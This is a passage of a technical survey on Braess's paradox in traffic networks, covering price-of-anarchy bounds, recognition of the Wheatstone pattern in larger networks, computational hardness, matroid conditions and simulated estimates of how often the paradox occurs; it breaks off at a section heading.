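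Because the bridge ratio cannot exceed the price of anarchy, opening one or more new links can lengthen trips by at most a third when travel times are affine functions of traffic. The price of anarchy is 4/3 both on Pigou's roads and in the unit example at a demand of 1. In the unit example the bridge ratio is also 4/3, because the optimal traffic pattern is the same as the equilibrium with the bridge closed.

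The limit is lower when part of the travel time is fixed. If fixed times make up a share f of total travel time at equilibrium, the area in step 1 is QT(1 + f)/2, and the limit becomes 4/(3 + f). O'Hare and colleagues credit Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2008) with tighter bounds of this kind for polynomial travel-time functions. In Braess's example at a demand of 6, fixed times account for 220 of the 552 minutes, so the price of anarchy cannot exceed 1.18. If half of the travel time is fixed, trips take twice as long as they would on the same roads when empty. The limit is then 8/7, so a new link could lengthen trips by at most 14 percent.

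Suppose that in a symmetric network links 1 and 5 take b1x, links 2 and 4 take a2 + b2x, and the bridge takes no time. If b1 is greater than b2, the bridge ratio peaks at 4/(3 + b2/b1). With Braess's slopes of 10 and 1, the peak would be 1.29, but his bridge takes time to cross, which lowers it to 1.23. The peak is highest when traffic does not slow links 2 and 4, as in the unit example.

Penchina looked for the largest loss in 1997, before Roughgarden and Tardos published their proof. His *Braess' Paradox* presents a "minimal critical network" with as few independent parameters as possible, where the penalty from the bridge is larger than earlier researchers had noted.

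### Steeper costs

The loss can be larger when travel times rise more steeply with traffic. We can see this by changing the travel time on links 1 and 5 of the unit example from x to x^k and keeping the demand at 1.

With the bridge open, everyone still takes the zigzag path, and a trip takes 2. With the bridge closed, links 1 and 5 carry half a unit each, and a trip takes 1 + 2^−k. The bridge ratio is therefore 2/(1 + 2^−k), which approaches 2 as k increases.

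| Power k | Time, bridge open | Time, bridge closed | Optimum, bridge open | Bridge ratio | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.60 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.88 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.001 | 0.57 | 2.00 | 3.51 |

When k is large, links 1 and 5 have almost no delay at half load but are badly congested at full load. Closing the bridge halves their load and removes nearly all of their delay. A controller can do better by keeping the bridge open and limiting the traffic across it so that links 1 and 5 stay just below congestion. At k = 10, the optimum puts 57 percent of the traffic on the zigzag path.

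The price of anarchy in this table matches the general limit that Roughgarden published in 2003 for polynomial costs of degree k:

1 / [1 − k(k + 1)^(−(k + 1)/k)].

This limit grows without bound as k increases, but the bridge ratio in the Wheatstone network never exceeds 2, however steeply travel times rise with traffic. To see why, suppose that opening the bridge lengthens trips, and call the new travel time T.

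1. Links 2 and 4 must both carry less traffic than before. If link 2 did not, link 5 would carry no more than before. Neither would link 4, since all its traffic continues onto link 5. The lower path would then be no slower than before, and trips could not have become longer. The same reasoning applies to link 4 and the upper path.
2. Some drivers must therefore be using the bridge, so T is the sum of the times on links 1, 3 and 5. The upper and lower paths each take at least T.
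3. Adding the times on the upper and lower paths shows that 2T is at most the sum of the times on links 1, 2, 4 and 5. Links 1 and 5 together take at most T, so T is at most the time on link 2 plus the time on link 4.
4. Before the bridge opened, neither of these links took longer than a whole trip, and both now carry less traffic. T is therefore at most twice the old travel time.

Step 3 also gives the planner a quick upper limit on trip times. If a bridge lengthens trips, each takes at most the sum of today's times on links 2 and 4. In Braess's example at a demand of 6, this sum is 106 minutes, and trips actually take 92 minutes with the bridge.

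Added links can slow travellers more in larger networks. Roughgarden proved that in a network with n nodes, one origin and one destination, closing links can cut the equilibrium travel time by at most a factor of n/2, rounded down, and that some networks reach this limit. The limit is a factor of 2 for four nodes and 5 for ten.

But to get the larger gains, a planner must close several links together, and finding the right ones can be very difficult. Lin, Roughgarden, Tardos and Walkover proved in 2011 that closing one link cuts travel time by at most a factor of 2, and closing c links by at most a factor of c + 1. The four-node network is therefore already the worst case for a single added link.

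### Light and heavy traffic

These limits apply to the worst network at its worst level of demand. In any one network, the price of anarchy depends on the amount of traffic. With affine costs, it is low when traffic is very light or very heavy, and the graph of travel time shows why.

Below the first breakpoint, the graph is a straight line. The average height of a straight line between 0 and 2Q is its height at Q, so the optimum and the equilibrium take equally long as long as 2Q is below that breakpoint. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 until demand reaches half the first breakpoint (1/2 in the unit example and 1.82 in Braess's). Above the last breakpoint, the graph is a straight line again. The bends at lower demand still affect the average, but less as Q grows, and the difference between the price of anarchy and 1 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/Q². O'Hare and colleagues found the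 same rate for a set of parallel roads.

Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *When is selfish routing bad?*, proved that the price of anarchy tends to 1 in both light and heavy traffic for all polynomial cost functions, in networks of any shape with any number of origins and destinations. This can fail for other cost functions. In their counterexample, three parallel roads have smooth cost functions that curve upwards but whose rate of growth keeps oscillating however light or heavy the traffic, so the price of anarchy stays clearly above 1 at every demand.

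Between the extremes, the price of anarchy usually rises and falls several times. O'Hare and colleagues attribute these changes to four kinds of event: a route joins or leaves the set of quickest routes at equilibrium, or joins or leaves the corresponding set at the optimum. Changes at equilibrium produce sharp corners in the curve, while changes at the optimum bend it smoothly. In the unit example, the curve begins to rise smoothly from 1 at a demand of 1/2, when the optimum starts to use the old paths. It peaks sharply at a demand of 1, when drivers start to use those paths, and has another corner at a demand of 2, when drivers abandon the bridge. Some of the effects on the slope have been proved, and the others are conjectures that O'Hare and colleagues support with numerical examples.

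For affine costs, Cominetti and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy can peak only at a breakpoint of the equilibrium. A planner looking for the worst demand therefore needs to check only the breakpoints, although a large network may have very many.

The price of anarchy can also peak more than once as demand grows. Cominetti and colleagues replace the bridge of one Wheatstone network with a complete copy of the unit example. The outer network has the same travel times as the unit example, except that its links 2 and 4 take 7. The price of anarchy rises to 8/7 at a demand of 1, returns to 1 at a demand of 2, and then rises to about 1.26 at a demand of 4. A planner who found no inefficiency at a demand of 2 therefore could not assume that more traffic would be harmless.

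With curved costs, checking the breakpoints is not enough. Cominetti and colleagues give an example of two parallel roads with travel times x and 1 + x², where x is the traffic on each road. The only breakpoint is at a demand of 1. At a demand of 3, the equilibrium and the optimum coincide, with 2 units on the first road and 1 on the second, but the price of anarchy rises again at higher demand before it finally declines.

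Errors in forecasting demand have a limited effect on the price of anarchy. *Sensitivity of Wardrop Equilibria* (Takalloo and Kwon, 2020) shows that if all demands grow by 10 percent, the price of anarchy grows by a factor of at most 1.1 with affine costs. With fourth-power costs, the factor could be as high as 1.46, so forecasts need more care when costs rise steeply with traffic.

### Several origins and destinations

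With many origins and destinations, the half-demand rule still holds if the planner halves every demand. *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Wang, Shao and Wu, 2026) also extends the result about peaks. With affine costs, the combinations of demands divide into regions within which travellers use the same paths, and the price of anarchy in each region is highest on its boundary.

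They illustrate this with Fisk's three towns. Travel time on each of the stretches a–b and b–c equals its traffic, and a separate road from a to c takes 90 plus its traffic. Suppose 30 units travel from a to b, 30 from b to c and 15 from a to c. At equilibrium, all 15 go through b. Each stretch then carries 45 units, so the trip through b takes 90, the same as on the empty separate road. A controller would move all 15 to the separate road. Their trips would lengthen to 105, but the other 60 units would each save 15. Total travel time would fall from 4,050 to 3,375, so the price of anarchy is 1.2.

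Wang and colleagues also studied Sioux Falls, a standard test network with 24 nodes, 76 links and 528 pairs of origins and destinations. When they raised demand between all the pairs in proportion, they found 247 breakpoints. A change in demand between one pair could alter the routes that travellers between other pairs took, so a planner cannot always study the trips over a bridge in isolation.

In models of real road networks, the price of anarchy is usually far below its theoretical limit. O'Hare and colleagues discuss price-of-anarchy curves that Youn, Gastner and Jeong published in 2008 for trips between single pairs of places in Boston, London and New York. Travel times in those models depend on the tenth power of traffic, which puts the limit at about 3.5, but none of the curves rises above about 1.3.

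Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues modelled Sioux Falls with travel times that depend on the fourth power of traffic, and limited travellers between each pair of places to the five routes that are quickest on empty roads. The price of anarchy was exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, and about 1.005 at the network's median traffic of about 360,000.

A value this low also means that closing roads in that model could reduce total travel time by no more than about 0.5 percent, because a controller could have chosen the resulting traffic pattern with every road open. Travellers between particular places might still gain more, at the expense of others.

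## Recognising the Wheatstone pattern inside larger networks

A planner usually has a map with hundreds or thousands of junctions, and first wants to know whether the paradox can arise there. With one origin and one destination, the answer depends only on the network's shape. Some choice of travel times and demand produces the paradox if and only if the network contains a Wheatstone network.

Milchtaich proved this in 2006. Murchland had asserted in 1970, without proof, that closing links cannot help in a series-parallel network, and Calvert and Keady had stated a version for physical networks in 1993.

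### What it means to contain a Wheatstone network

A larger network contains a Wheatstone network if one can build it from the smaller network by repeating three operations in any order:

- split a link in two by placing a new node partway along it
- add a link between two existing nodes
- attach a link to the origin or the destination, and make its far end the new origin or destination.

Each side of the Wheatstone diamond may be a long chain of roads, and the diamond may lie in the middle of the map, with one road leading to it and another leading away.

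A series-parallel network is one that can be built from single links by joining networks end to end or side by side. It never contains a Wheatstone network, and R. J. Duffin proved in 1965 that every other network does. Milchtaich gives a short proof for networks of two-way roads. If a network is not series-parallel, two of its routes pass some pair of nodes in opposite orders. Let i and j be such a pair, with the first route visiting i before j and the second visiting j before i, chosen so that the stretch of the first route between them is as long as possible. On the first route, let i′ be the last node before i that the second route also visits, and let j′ be the first such node after j.

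The second route then visits i′, j, i and j′ in that order. The first route adds a path from i′ to i and another from j to j′, each meeting the second route only at its endpoints. Together they form a diamond with ends i′ and j′ and a bridge from j to i.

### A test by reduction

There is no need to search for the diamond directly. Fiorenza and Gorla (2026), in *An Incremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox*, define series-parallel networks by two reductions, which a planner can carry out on paper:

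1. Delete every link that lies on no route from o to d, where a route may visit each node only once.
2. If two links lead from the same node to the same node, replace them with one link.
3. If a node other than o or d has exactly one link in and one link out, remove the node and join the two links into one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither applies.

If a single link from o to d remains, the network is series-parallel. The order of the reductions does not affect the result.

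The following network comes from an example by Fiorenza and Gorla, with the nodes relabelled. Its one-way links are o→a, a→e, e→f, f→d, a→b, b→c, c→d and f→b. It also has four links that no driver would use. Two are dead ends, o→g and f→h, and the other two form a detour, e→k→a, that returns to a node already visited.

Step 1 removes the dead ends and the detour. Step 3 removes e and c, which leaves o→a, a→f, f→d, a→b, b→d and f→b. Nodes a, f and b now have three links each, and no two links join the same pair of nodes, so the reduction stops. The remaining links form a Wheatstone network with f→b as the bridge, plus the road o→a leading to it.

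The same network passes without f→b. Step 3 removes e and f on one side and b and c on the other, leaving two links from a to d. Step 2 replaces them with one, and step 3 then removes a, so only the link o→d is left.

### Why the shape decides

To prove one half of the theorem, we need travel times that produce the paradox in any network containing the diamond. We can give the diamond the travel times of the unit example. In the network above, let a→e, e→f, b→c and c→d each take x/2, so that each pair of links together takes x. Let a→b and f→d take 1, and let f→b and o→a take no time. At a demand of 1, every trip takes 2 with f→b open and 1.5 with it closed. If the network had other links, we would make them so slow that nobody used them.

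This half of the theorem guarantees only that harmful travel times exist. They may look nothing like those of the actual roads.

The other half is that no travel times produce the paradox in a series-parallel network. Suppose a planner improves some links, or opens new ones, while demand stays the same. The proof depends on finding a route whose links all carried traffic before the improvement and carry no more of it now. In a series-parallel network, such a route always exists:

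- If the network consists of two parts joined end to end, all the traffic passes through both parts. We find a suitable route in each part and join the two.
- If the parts are side by side, they share the traffic. At least one part that was in use before now receives no more than it did, so we look for the route there.
- Repeating this leads to ever smaller parts, and finally to single links.

Drivers used every link on this route before the improvement, so each link lay on a quickest route. A driver who follows only such links reaches each node as early as possible, so the whole route was also a quickest route. None of its links has become slower, because none carries more traffic and the planner made none of them worse, so the route takes no longer than a trip took before. At the new equilibrium, no trip takes longer than this route, so no driver's trip is slower than before.

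In Braess's 1968 example at a demand of 6, no such route exists. Opening the bridge raises the traffic on links 1 and 5 from 3 to 4 units each. The upper path begins with link 1 and the lower path ends with link 5, so both paths in use gain traffic on one of their links.

The proof assumes only that the travel time on each link depends on that link's traffic alone and never falls as traffic grows, so the costs need not be affine.

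### When drivers differ

Braess's paradox cannot occur in a series-parallel network, but travellers' choices can still be inefficient. Milchtaich's seaside town is a network of two pairs of parallel links joined end to end, with one pair for each day. Everyone goes to the near beach on both days, although taking turns would reduce everyone's cost from 4 to 3.5.

To rule this out as well, Milchtaich needs a stricter condition, which he calls linearly independent routes. Each route must have at least one link that no other route uses. The beach network fails this condition because a visitor can combine either choice on Saturday with either choice on Sunday. Every network that satisfies the condition can be built from single links by joining networks side by side or adding one link at either end.

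The stricter condition also matters when people face different costs. Suppose half the visitors must pay a large fee to use the near beach on Saturday, and the other half must pay it on Sunday. Each half avoids the fee by going to the far beach on its expensive day, and everyone's cost falls from 4 to 3.5. Raising costs has made everyone better off, even though the network is series-parallel.

| Two-way network | Can raising link costs help everyone, if all drivers face the same costs? | Can it, if costs differ between drivers? | Can reassigning drivers help everyone? |
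|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a Wheatstone network | yes | yes | yes |
| Series-parallel, but routes not independent | no | yes | yes |
| Linearly independent routes | no | no | no |

Each "yes" in the table means that the effect occurs for some costs.

A turning ban has a similar effect to the fees. If nobody may go to the near beach on both days, the cost again falls to 3.5. This is why, in the network where u and v merge into one node, banning a turn shortened trips but closing a road could not. The theorem about series-parallel networks covers changes to links, but not rules about which links a driver may combine.

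### One-way roads and several destinations

Milchtaich's theorem treats every link as a two-way road whose travel time may differ by direction. According to *A Faster Algorithm for Recognizing Directed Graphs Invulnerable to Braess's Paradox* (Matsubayashi and Saito, 2023), Chen, Diao and Hu proved the same result for one-way links, provided every link lies on some route.

The directions of the links matter. Suppose link 4 of the Wheatstone network runs from v to o instead of from o to v. A map without arrows would still show the diamond, but nobody travelling from o to d would use link 4. The remaining links form a series-parallel network, so the bridge cannot slow anyone.

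Independent routes do not rule out the paradox in one-way networks. The routes of the one-way Wheatstone network are independent by the definition above, since each has a link of its own: link 2 for the upper path, link 4 for the lower and the bridge for the zigzag. For one-way networks, Milchtaich refers to a stronger condition by Holzman and Law-Yone, which forbids any three routes where the first uses link a but not link b, the second uses b but not a, and the third uses both. The Wheatstone network breaks this condition because the upper path uses link 1 but not link 5, the lower path uses link 5 but not link 1, and the zigzag path uses both.

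A network with one origin and one destination needs at least four nodes to show the paradox, because every three-node network is series-parallel once we delete the unused links. With two origin-destination pairs, three nodes are enough for a new road to do harm. Suppose 2 units of traffic travel from town a to town c on a road whose travel time is always 3, and 1 unit travels from b to c on a road whose travel time equals its traffic. A planner then opens a road from a to b with a travel time of 1.

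Before the road opens, trips from a take 3 and trips from b take 1. Once it opens, drivers from a start going through b, because that trip at first takes only 2. They keep switching until 1 unit of them uses the road from b to c, raising its travel time to 2. Trips from a then still take 3 by either route, while trips from b take 2 instead of 1. No one's trip is faster than before, and total travel time has risen from 7 to 8.

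This differs from Braess's example, where every driver loses time. Chen, Wang and Yu (2026), in *A Combinatorial Characterization of Immunity to the Strong Braess Paradox*, count it as a paradox because an improvement makes at least one group of travellers worse off. They point out that a single group choosing between a route of two consecutive roads and a separate single road does not cause the paradox by itself, but that it can arise when other groups must use one of the two consecutive roads.

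Even a fall in demand can do harm on such a map. *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox* (Fujishige, Goemans and colleagues, 2015) gives an example that fits the same three towns. Travel time on the road from a to b equals its traffic, and a separate road from a to c always takes 2. The road from b to c takes no time until it carries 10 units, after which its travel time equals the excess over 10. One unit travels from a to c, 2 units from a to b, and 10 from b to c.

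At first, the 2 units of traffic from a to b make the route through b too slow for drivers going from a to c, and total travel time is 6. If those 2 units switch to a new railway, the drivers going from a to c move to the route through b. The road from b to c then carries 11 units of traffic, each taking 1 unit of time, and total travel time rises to 12.

### Could it happen, and does it happen?

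A planner can ask whether a network would show the paradox with some set of travel times, or whether it does with its actual travel times. The first question is much easier for a computer to answer.

#### Checking the shape

For two-way roads, a computer can delete the unused links and run the reduction test in time proportional to the size of the network. With one-way roads, it is difficult to identify the unused links. A link is useful only if one path leads from the origin to its start and another leads from its end to the destination, with no node in common. The link e→k in the earlier example fails because any path onward from k must return to a, which the driver has already visited.

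Cenciarelli, Gorla and Salvo (2016), in *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Detecting the Possibility of Braess Paradox*, prove that finding all the useless links is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large network. Earlier researchers had therefore conjectured that recognising vulnerable one-way networks, those in which some travel times produce the paradox, was also intractable. Cenciarelli and colleagues disproved this by searching for the diamond without first removing the useless links. For a network with n nodes and m links, their method takes at most a constant multiple of nm² steps.

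Matsubayashi and Saito reduced this to m², a reduction by a factor of about 1,000 in a network of 1,000 nodes. Their algorithm cuts the network at nodes that every route must pass through, separates the pieces into parallel parts, and repeats this on each part until it finds a diamond or only single links remain. If it finds no diamond, it also returns the network with its useless links removed, even though that task is NP-hard in general.

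Two algorithms from 2026 avoid repeating the whole test each time a road network changes. Fiorenza and Gorla deal with added links. A vulnerable network stays vulnerable however many links a planner adds, so only networks that are not yet vulnerable need checking. A new link may also make previously useless links useful. In the earlier network without f→b, for example, f→h is a dead end, but adding a link from h to b makes f→h→b a bridge.

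*A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (Fiorenza, Gorla and Salvo, 2026) deals with removed links. Removing a link can end a network's vulnerability to the paradox but never create it. A useless link stays useless when other links are removed, so the algorithm can ignore it from then on. Over a long series of changes, both algorithms need an average of about m steps per change.

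Passing this test is more informative than failing it. If a network passes, a planner can rule out the paradox whatever the travel times or demand, as long as no links are added. But almost any street map fails. Two adjoining city blocks form a Wheatstone network for drivers crossing from one corner to the opposite one, with the street between the blocks as the bridge. Large random networks nearly always show the paradox.

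#### Checking the actual travel times

Roughgarden proved in 2001 that, given the travel times and demand, it is NP-hard to decide whether closing some set of links would shorten trips. Judging a single bridge is still easy, since a planner only has to compute the equilibrium with and without it. Testing each link's closure separately takes only one further calculation per link. The difficulty comes from closing several links together, because there are so many possible combinations. The Sioux Falls test network, for example, has 76 links and so about 7.6 × 10²² possible sets of closures.

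A network built around the unit example shows why there may be no quick way to recognise the pattern. The network contains a town with two entrances, A and B, and two exits, C and D. The town's streets are all one-way and take no time to travel. The road from the origin to A and the road from D to the destination each have a travel time equal to the traffic on that road. The road from the origin to B and the road from C to the destination each have a travel time of 1. The demand is 1.

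If drivers can get from A to D, they all do, and a trip takes 2. If a planner could close streets so that drivers who enter at A leave at C and those who enter at B leave at D, half the drivers would take each route and a trip would take 1.5. But if the two routes share a junction, drivers from A can switch there to the route leading to D, and trips take 2 again. The planner can therefore shorten trips only by finding a path from A to C and a path from B to D that share no junction. Deciding whether two such paths exist is NP-hard, and Cenciarelli and colleagues use this to show that useless links are hard to find.

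The same example shows that approximate answers are also hard to find, because its only possible trip times are 1.5 and 2. When each road's travel time is an affine function of its traffic, no fast method can guarantee a travel time within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best that closures can achieve, unless every problem in the class NP has a fast solution. Leaving every road open already guarantees 4/3, so a fast method can't offer a better worst-case guarantee than closing no roads. Real networks may be far easier than the worst case, and a planner who finds a helpful closure by luck or experience can check it quickly.

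### Grids of identical streets

Lu and Miller studied a case between knowing only a network's shape and knowing every travel time, in which all the original roads are alike. Their networks are rectangular grids of one-way streets, with traffic going from one corner to the opposite corner. Travel time on every street is the same affine function of traffic and increases with it. The planner adds one road with its own travel-time function.

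Any grid of two or more blocks contains a Wheatstone network, so the theorem about shape leaves the paradox possible. Lu and Miller found that it is nevertheless rare when the streets are identical. An added road from u to v can slow traffic, for some choice of the costs, exactly when two conditions hold:

- v is more blocks along the way from origin to destination than u is.
- If every street were an equal resistor, current would flow from v to u, not from u to v.

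The first condition gives drivers a reason to use the new road, because the road lets them skip some blocks and the fixed travel time on those streets. The second condition makes their use of the road harmful. The paradox in the Wheatstone network depends on the same combination.

In square grids smaller than 7 by 7 blocks, no added road meets both conditions. Lu and Miller counted the harmful roads in every grid with sides of up to 100 blocks. Harmful roads make up the largest share of all possible added roads, about 4.1 percent, in grids about twice as long as they are wide. The counts include every road that could do harm under some costs, so the share may be smaller under any particular costs.

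The possible loss is also smaller than in networks generally. If the grid measures m by n blocks and k is (m + n) divided by one less than the longer side, an added road can multiply travel time by at most

1 + 1/(k + 2√k).

This limit is about 1.19 for a grid of 7 by 7 blocks and approaches 1.207 for very large square grids. It is about 1.25 for 100 by 50 blocks and approaches the general limit of 4/3 only when the grid is long and very thin. Lu and Miller also prove that an added road can do the most harm only if it takes no time to cross, like the bridge in the unit example.

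These figures do not apply directly to real cities, where streets differ in width and speed and most trips do not run between opposite corners. The results do show that knowing a network contains the pattern gives little indication of how many new roads would be harmful.

### Choices other than routes

A route is a set of links, and people choose sets of shared resources in other settings too. For example, a company might lease cables to connect its offices, where each cable becomes more expensive as more companies use it. Fujishige and colleagues asked which kinds of choice rule out the paradox, whatever the resources cost.

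Their answer uses matroids, which are structures that allow one-for-one exchange. The permitted sets are the bases of a matroid if, for any two of them, any item found only in the first can be swapped for some item found only in the second to give another permitted set. The cable networks that connect all the offices without a loop have this property. Routes through the Wheatstone network lack it, because a driver who moves from the upper path to the zigzag path gives up link 2 but takes on both the bridge and link 5.

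Fujishige and colleagues distinguish two forms of the paradox. In the weak form, an improvement or a fall in demand raises the cost of some resource. In the strong form, it raises someone's total cost. They prove that the weak form is impossible exactly when each group chooses among the bases of a matroid, ignoring any permitted set that contains a smaller permitted set. The same condition is necessary and sufficient to rule out the strong form when there are at least two groups whose choices may overlap in any way.

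That last requirement is often stricter than a planner needs. A planner who knows which roads different groups share does not need a guarantee for every other arrangement. Fujishige and colleagues left open what happens when the overlap is fixed, and Chen and colleagues answered this in 2026. With the overlap fixed, some systems are safe from the paradox even though they are not matroids. For example, a single group may choose between a route of two roads in a row and a route of one separate road. This system is safe, but it is not a matroid because the two routes contain different numbers of roads.

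For a single group, Chen and colleagues consider every set of choices that could tie as the best. They write each set as a table with a row for each choice and a column for each resource, entering 1 if the choice uses the resource and 0 if it does not. They then add a column of ones and check which columns are combinations of others. The strong paradox is impossible exactly when neither of two small patterns of dependence among columns appears in any table, either as written or after certain simplifications.

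One of the two patterns is the Wheatstone network in another form. If we add a return link from d to o and ignore directions, the network has six links, one between each pair of its four nodes. This is the complete graph on four nodes, or K4, and the first pattern describes which sets of its links form loops. The other pattern has four columns, any two of which determine the remaining two. It cannot arise when a single group chooses among all the routes of a one-way network without loops, so in such networks we only need to look for the Wheatstone network.

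With several groups, a further condition ensures that they all use the shared resources in the same proportions. The three-town example does not meet this condition, because travellers from a to c add traffic to both roads in the row, while travellers from b to c add it to only one.

Chen and colleagues also show that whenever a system is not safe, a simple example of the paradox exists. In this example, every group has a demand of 1, every resource has an affine cost with a positive fixed part and a positive slope, and the harmful improvement is a small cut in the fixed part of one resource's cost. Considering only affine costs therefore never makes an unsafe system look safe.

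## How often the paradox occurs

Almost any street map contains the Wheatstone pattern, but the travel times on its streets may never produce the paradox. Estimates of how often it occurs range from nearly always to less than one time in 100,000, mainly because researchers counted different things. Some drew random travel times for the four-node network, some studied very large random networks, and others looked at streets that cities had closed.

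### An even chance

In *The Prevalence of Braess' Paradox*, Steinberg and Zangwill (1983) derived conditions under which a new route slows travellers in a general network. They assumed that the paths drivers used before the new route opened stay in use afterwards. They concluded from these conditions, not from counting cases in a sample of networks, that the paradox is "about as likely to occur as not occur".

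In the four-node network, such an assumption can give the paradox an even chance of occurring. If drivers use both old paths before the bridge opens and all three paths afterwards, the bridge lengthens trips exactly when the Braess number B = b1b5 − b2b4 is positive. If we draw the four slopes independently from the same distribution, B is positive half the time, because swapping the slopes of links 1 and 5 with those of links 2 and 4 gives an equally likely draw and reverses the sign of B.

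This reasoning covers only bridges that drivers use and that leave some traffic on both old paths. It leaves out bridges that save no time, which stay empty and do no harm, and the unit example at a demand of 1, where every driver takes the bridge.

Even among the bridges it covers, the chance of harm depends on demand. In heavy traffic, drivers abandon the bridge if B is positive and keep using it if B is negative. A planner who looked only at bridges still used at very high demand would therefore find that hardly any slowed traffic.

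### Random travel times on four nodes

In *The Likelihood of Braess' Paradox in Traffic Networks*, Zverovich (2018) drew both the fixed times and the slopes at random to find how often the paradox occurs, without assuming which paths drivers use. A network counted as showing the paradox if the bridge would slow drivers at some level of demand. This happens when B is positive and two further inequalities hold. These involve p = a4 − a1 − a3 and q = a2 − a3 − a5, the savings from using the bridge on empty roads.

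The two inequalities always hold if p and q are both positive, and never hold if both are negative. If only one is positive, the slopes decide. Since B is positive half of the time whatever the fixed times are, the probability of the paradox lies between

- half the probability that both p and q are positive, and
- half the probability that at least one of them is.

For example, suppose that every fixed time is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Then p and q are each positive with probability 1/6. Both are positive with probability 1/20, so at least one is positive with probability 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/20 = 17/60. The paradox therefore has a probability between 2.5 and 14.2 percent. In the simulations it was about 5 percent.

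Zverovich made up to a million random draws for each combination of distributions. The table includes several Erlang-k distributions, which describe the sum of k independent, exponentially distributed amounts. The larger k is, the more closely the fixed times cluster around their mean.

| Distribution of fixed times | Limits that Zverovich proved | Simulated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.5 to 14.2% | 5 to 6% |
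| Exponential | 4.1 to 20.9% | 9 to 11% |
| Erlang-2 | 2.5 to 16.3% | 6 to 7% |
| Erlang-4 | 1 to 10.3% | 3% |
| Erlang-16 | below 1% | 0.05 to 0.07% |
| Erlang-28 | below 0.1% | 0.001 to 0.003% |

Each range in the last column covers nine different distributions for the slopes, so the choice of distribution hardly matters. The fixed times matter far more, because p or q can be positive only if link 2 or link 4 takes longer, when empty, than two other links combined. That link must therefore take more than twice as long as at least one of those two, which seldom happens when the fixed times are all close to their mean.

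The paradox occurs more often when a few roads are much slower than the rest. The highest probability in the simulations was 14 percent, for an extremely lopsided log-normal distribution that Zverovich considers uncommon for roads. Typical probabilities were at most 10 percent. For networks of motorway sections and British A roads, Zverovich favours the Erlang-2 distribution, which gives a probability of 6 percent.

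The probability falls further if each link of the diamond is a long chain of roads. Zverovich considers chains of eight motorway sections, each with Erlang-2 costs. A chain's total cost then follows the Erlang-16 distribution, and the probability drops from 6 percent to 0.06 percent. Long and short sections tend to average out along a chain, so the five chains have similar fixed times.

These are the probabilities that a network shows the paradox at some demand, however narrow the harmful range and however small the delay. At the particular demand a planner faces, the probability would be lower. Independent draws also leave out geography. If all the roads were straight and equally fast, going from u to d through v could never be quicker on empty roads than going directly, so q could not be positive. The same applies to p, so the paradox could not occur. For it to occur in a real network,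 differences in speed or detours in the old roads must make the bridge a shortcut.

### Roads in a hierarchy

In Zverovich's simulations, a road's fixed time is unrelated to its slope. In reality, a minor road is often both slower than a motorway when empty and easier to clog. The hierarchical model that Moreira and Zverovich published in November 2026 links the two by multiplying the fixed time by a factor k and the slope by a factor l at each step down in class from motorways.

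Each estimate is the share of 10 million networks, with link classes and the two factors drawn at random, in which the bridge would slow drivers at some level of demand. With ten equally likely classes and both factors spread evenly between 1 and 10, about 0.5 percent of the networks showed the paradox. With four classes, as in the British system of motorways, A roads, B roads and local roads, the share was about 0.05 percent.

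The share of networks that show the paradox depends heavily on the two factors, k and l. It was highest, at 2.9 percent, when k averaged 9.5 and l averaged 1.5, which made lesser roads far slower when empty but only somewhat easier to clog. When both factors averaged 9.5 and varied little, none of the 10 million networks showed the paradox.

Moreira and Zverovich also prove that the paradox cannot occur if k is small enough. With four classes, the limit is the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. At that value, the slowest class takes exactly twice as long as the fastest on an empty road, so no single link can be slower than two others combined. A road with a 30 mph speed limit takes about 2.3 times as long as an equally long road with a 70 mph limit, which is not far above this twofold limit.

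The paradox is rarer in the hierarchical model because a road that is quicker than another when empty also clogs less easily. This removes most of the contrast between Braess's short and long roads, so the paradox requires a more unusual combination of road classes.

Moreira and Zverovich compare their range of 0.16 to 0.50 percent for Erlang-2 with the 6 percent that Zverovich found without a hierarchy. The comparison is loose because the Erlang-2 distribution describes the factors k and l in one case and the travel-time parameters themselves in the other. Road builders also do not assign classes at random. Moreira and Zverovich warn that their figures are not estimates of how common the paradox is on real roads.

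### Large random networks

The paradox seems far more common when a planner can close many links of a large network at once. In *Braess's Paradox in Large Random Graphs* (2006), Valiant and Roughgarden joined each pair of nodes in a large network with the same probability and gave each link an affine travel time with random coefficients. They showed that, as the number of nodes grows, the probability tends to 1 that, for some level of demand, closing some set of links shortens every trip by at least a fixed proportion.

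*Braess's Paradox in Expanders*, by Chung, Young and Zhao (2012), extended the result to a wider class of networks using a similar proof strategy.

#### How a large network resembles the four-node example

On a trip through such a network, a driver leaves the origin on one of its many links, crosses the middle of the network, and reaches the destination on one of the many links that lead to it.

The middle contains so many short paths that each carries little traffic, and enough of its links have almost no fixed time. Drivers can therefore cross it in almost no time, wherever they enter and leave, so it acts like the free bridge in the unit example.

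The links at the two ends correspond to the other four links. Some, like links 1 and 5, have almost no fixed travel time but slow down steeply as traffic increases. Others, like links 2 and 4, have a large fixed time but slow down less with traffic. Because the middle takes no time to cross, drivers can take a quick link at both ends and avoid the slow ones.

The proof divides the nodes between the origin and the destination into three groups and closes every link between different groups. In the first group, drivers arrive by quick links and must leave by slow ones, and the reverse is true in the second. These two groups work like the upper and lower paths once the bridge is closed. The third group contains all the other nodes, where traffic stays almost the same.

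A calculation for affine travel times shows why this helps. Suppose a trip takes 2c before the closures, c at each end, and each end has one quick link and one slow link. The quick links have slope s and no fixed time, so each carries c/s. The slow links have a smaller slope r but a fixed time of c, so they carry nothing.

After the closures, each quick link is paired with a slow link. If a trip still takes 2c, c of that is fixed time and the other c is the delay from traffic on the two links. Each pair therefore carries c/(s + r), and the two pairs together carry 2c/(s + r). This is more than c/s because r is smaller than s. The network can now carry more traffic at the same travel time, so the original traffic has shorter trips.

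In the unit example, where c = s = 1 and r = 0, closing the bridge doubles the demand the network can serve with trips of length 2, from 1 to 2.

#### What "some demand" leaves open

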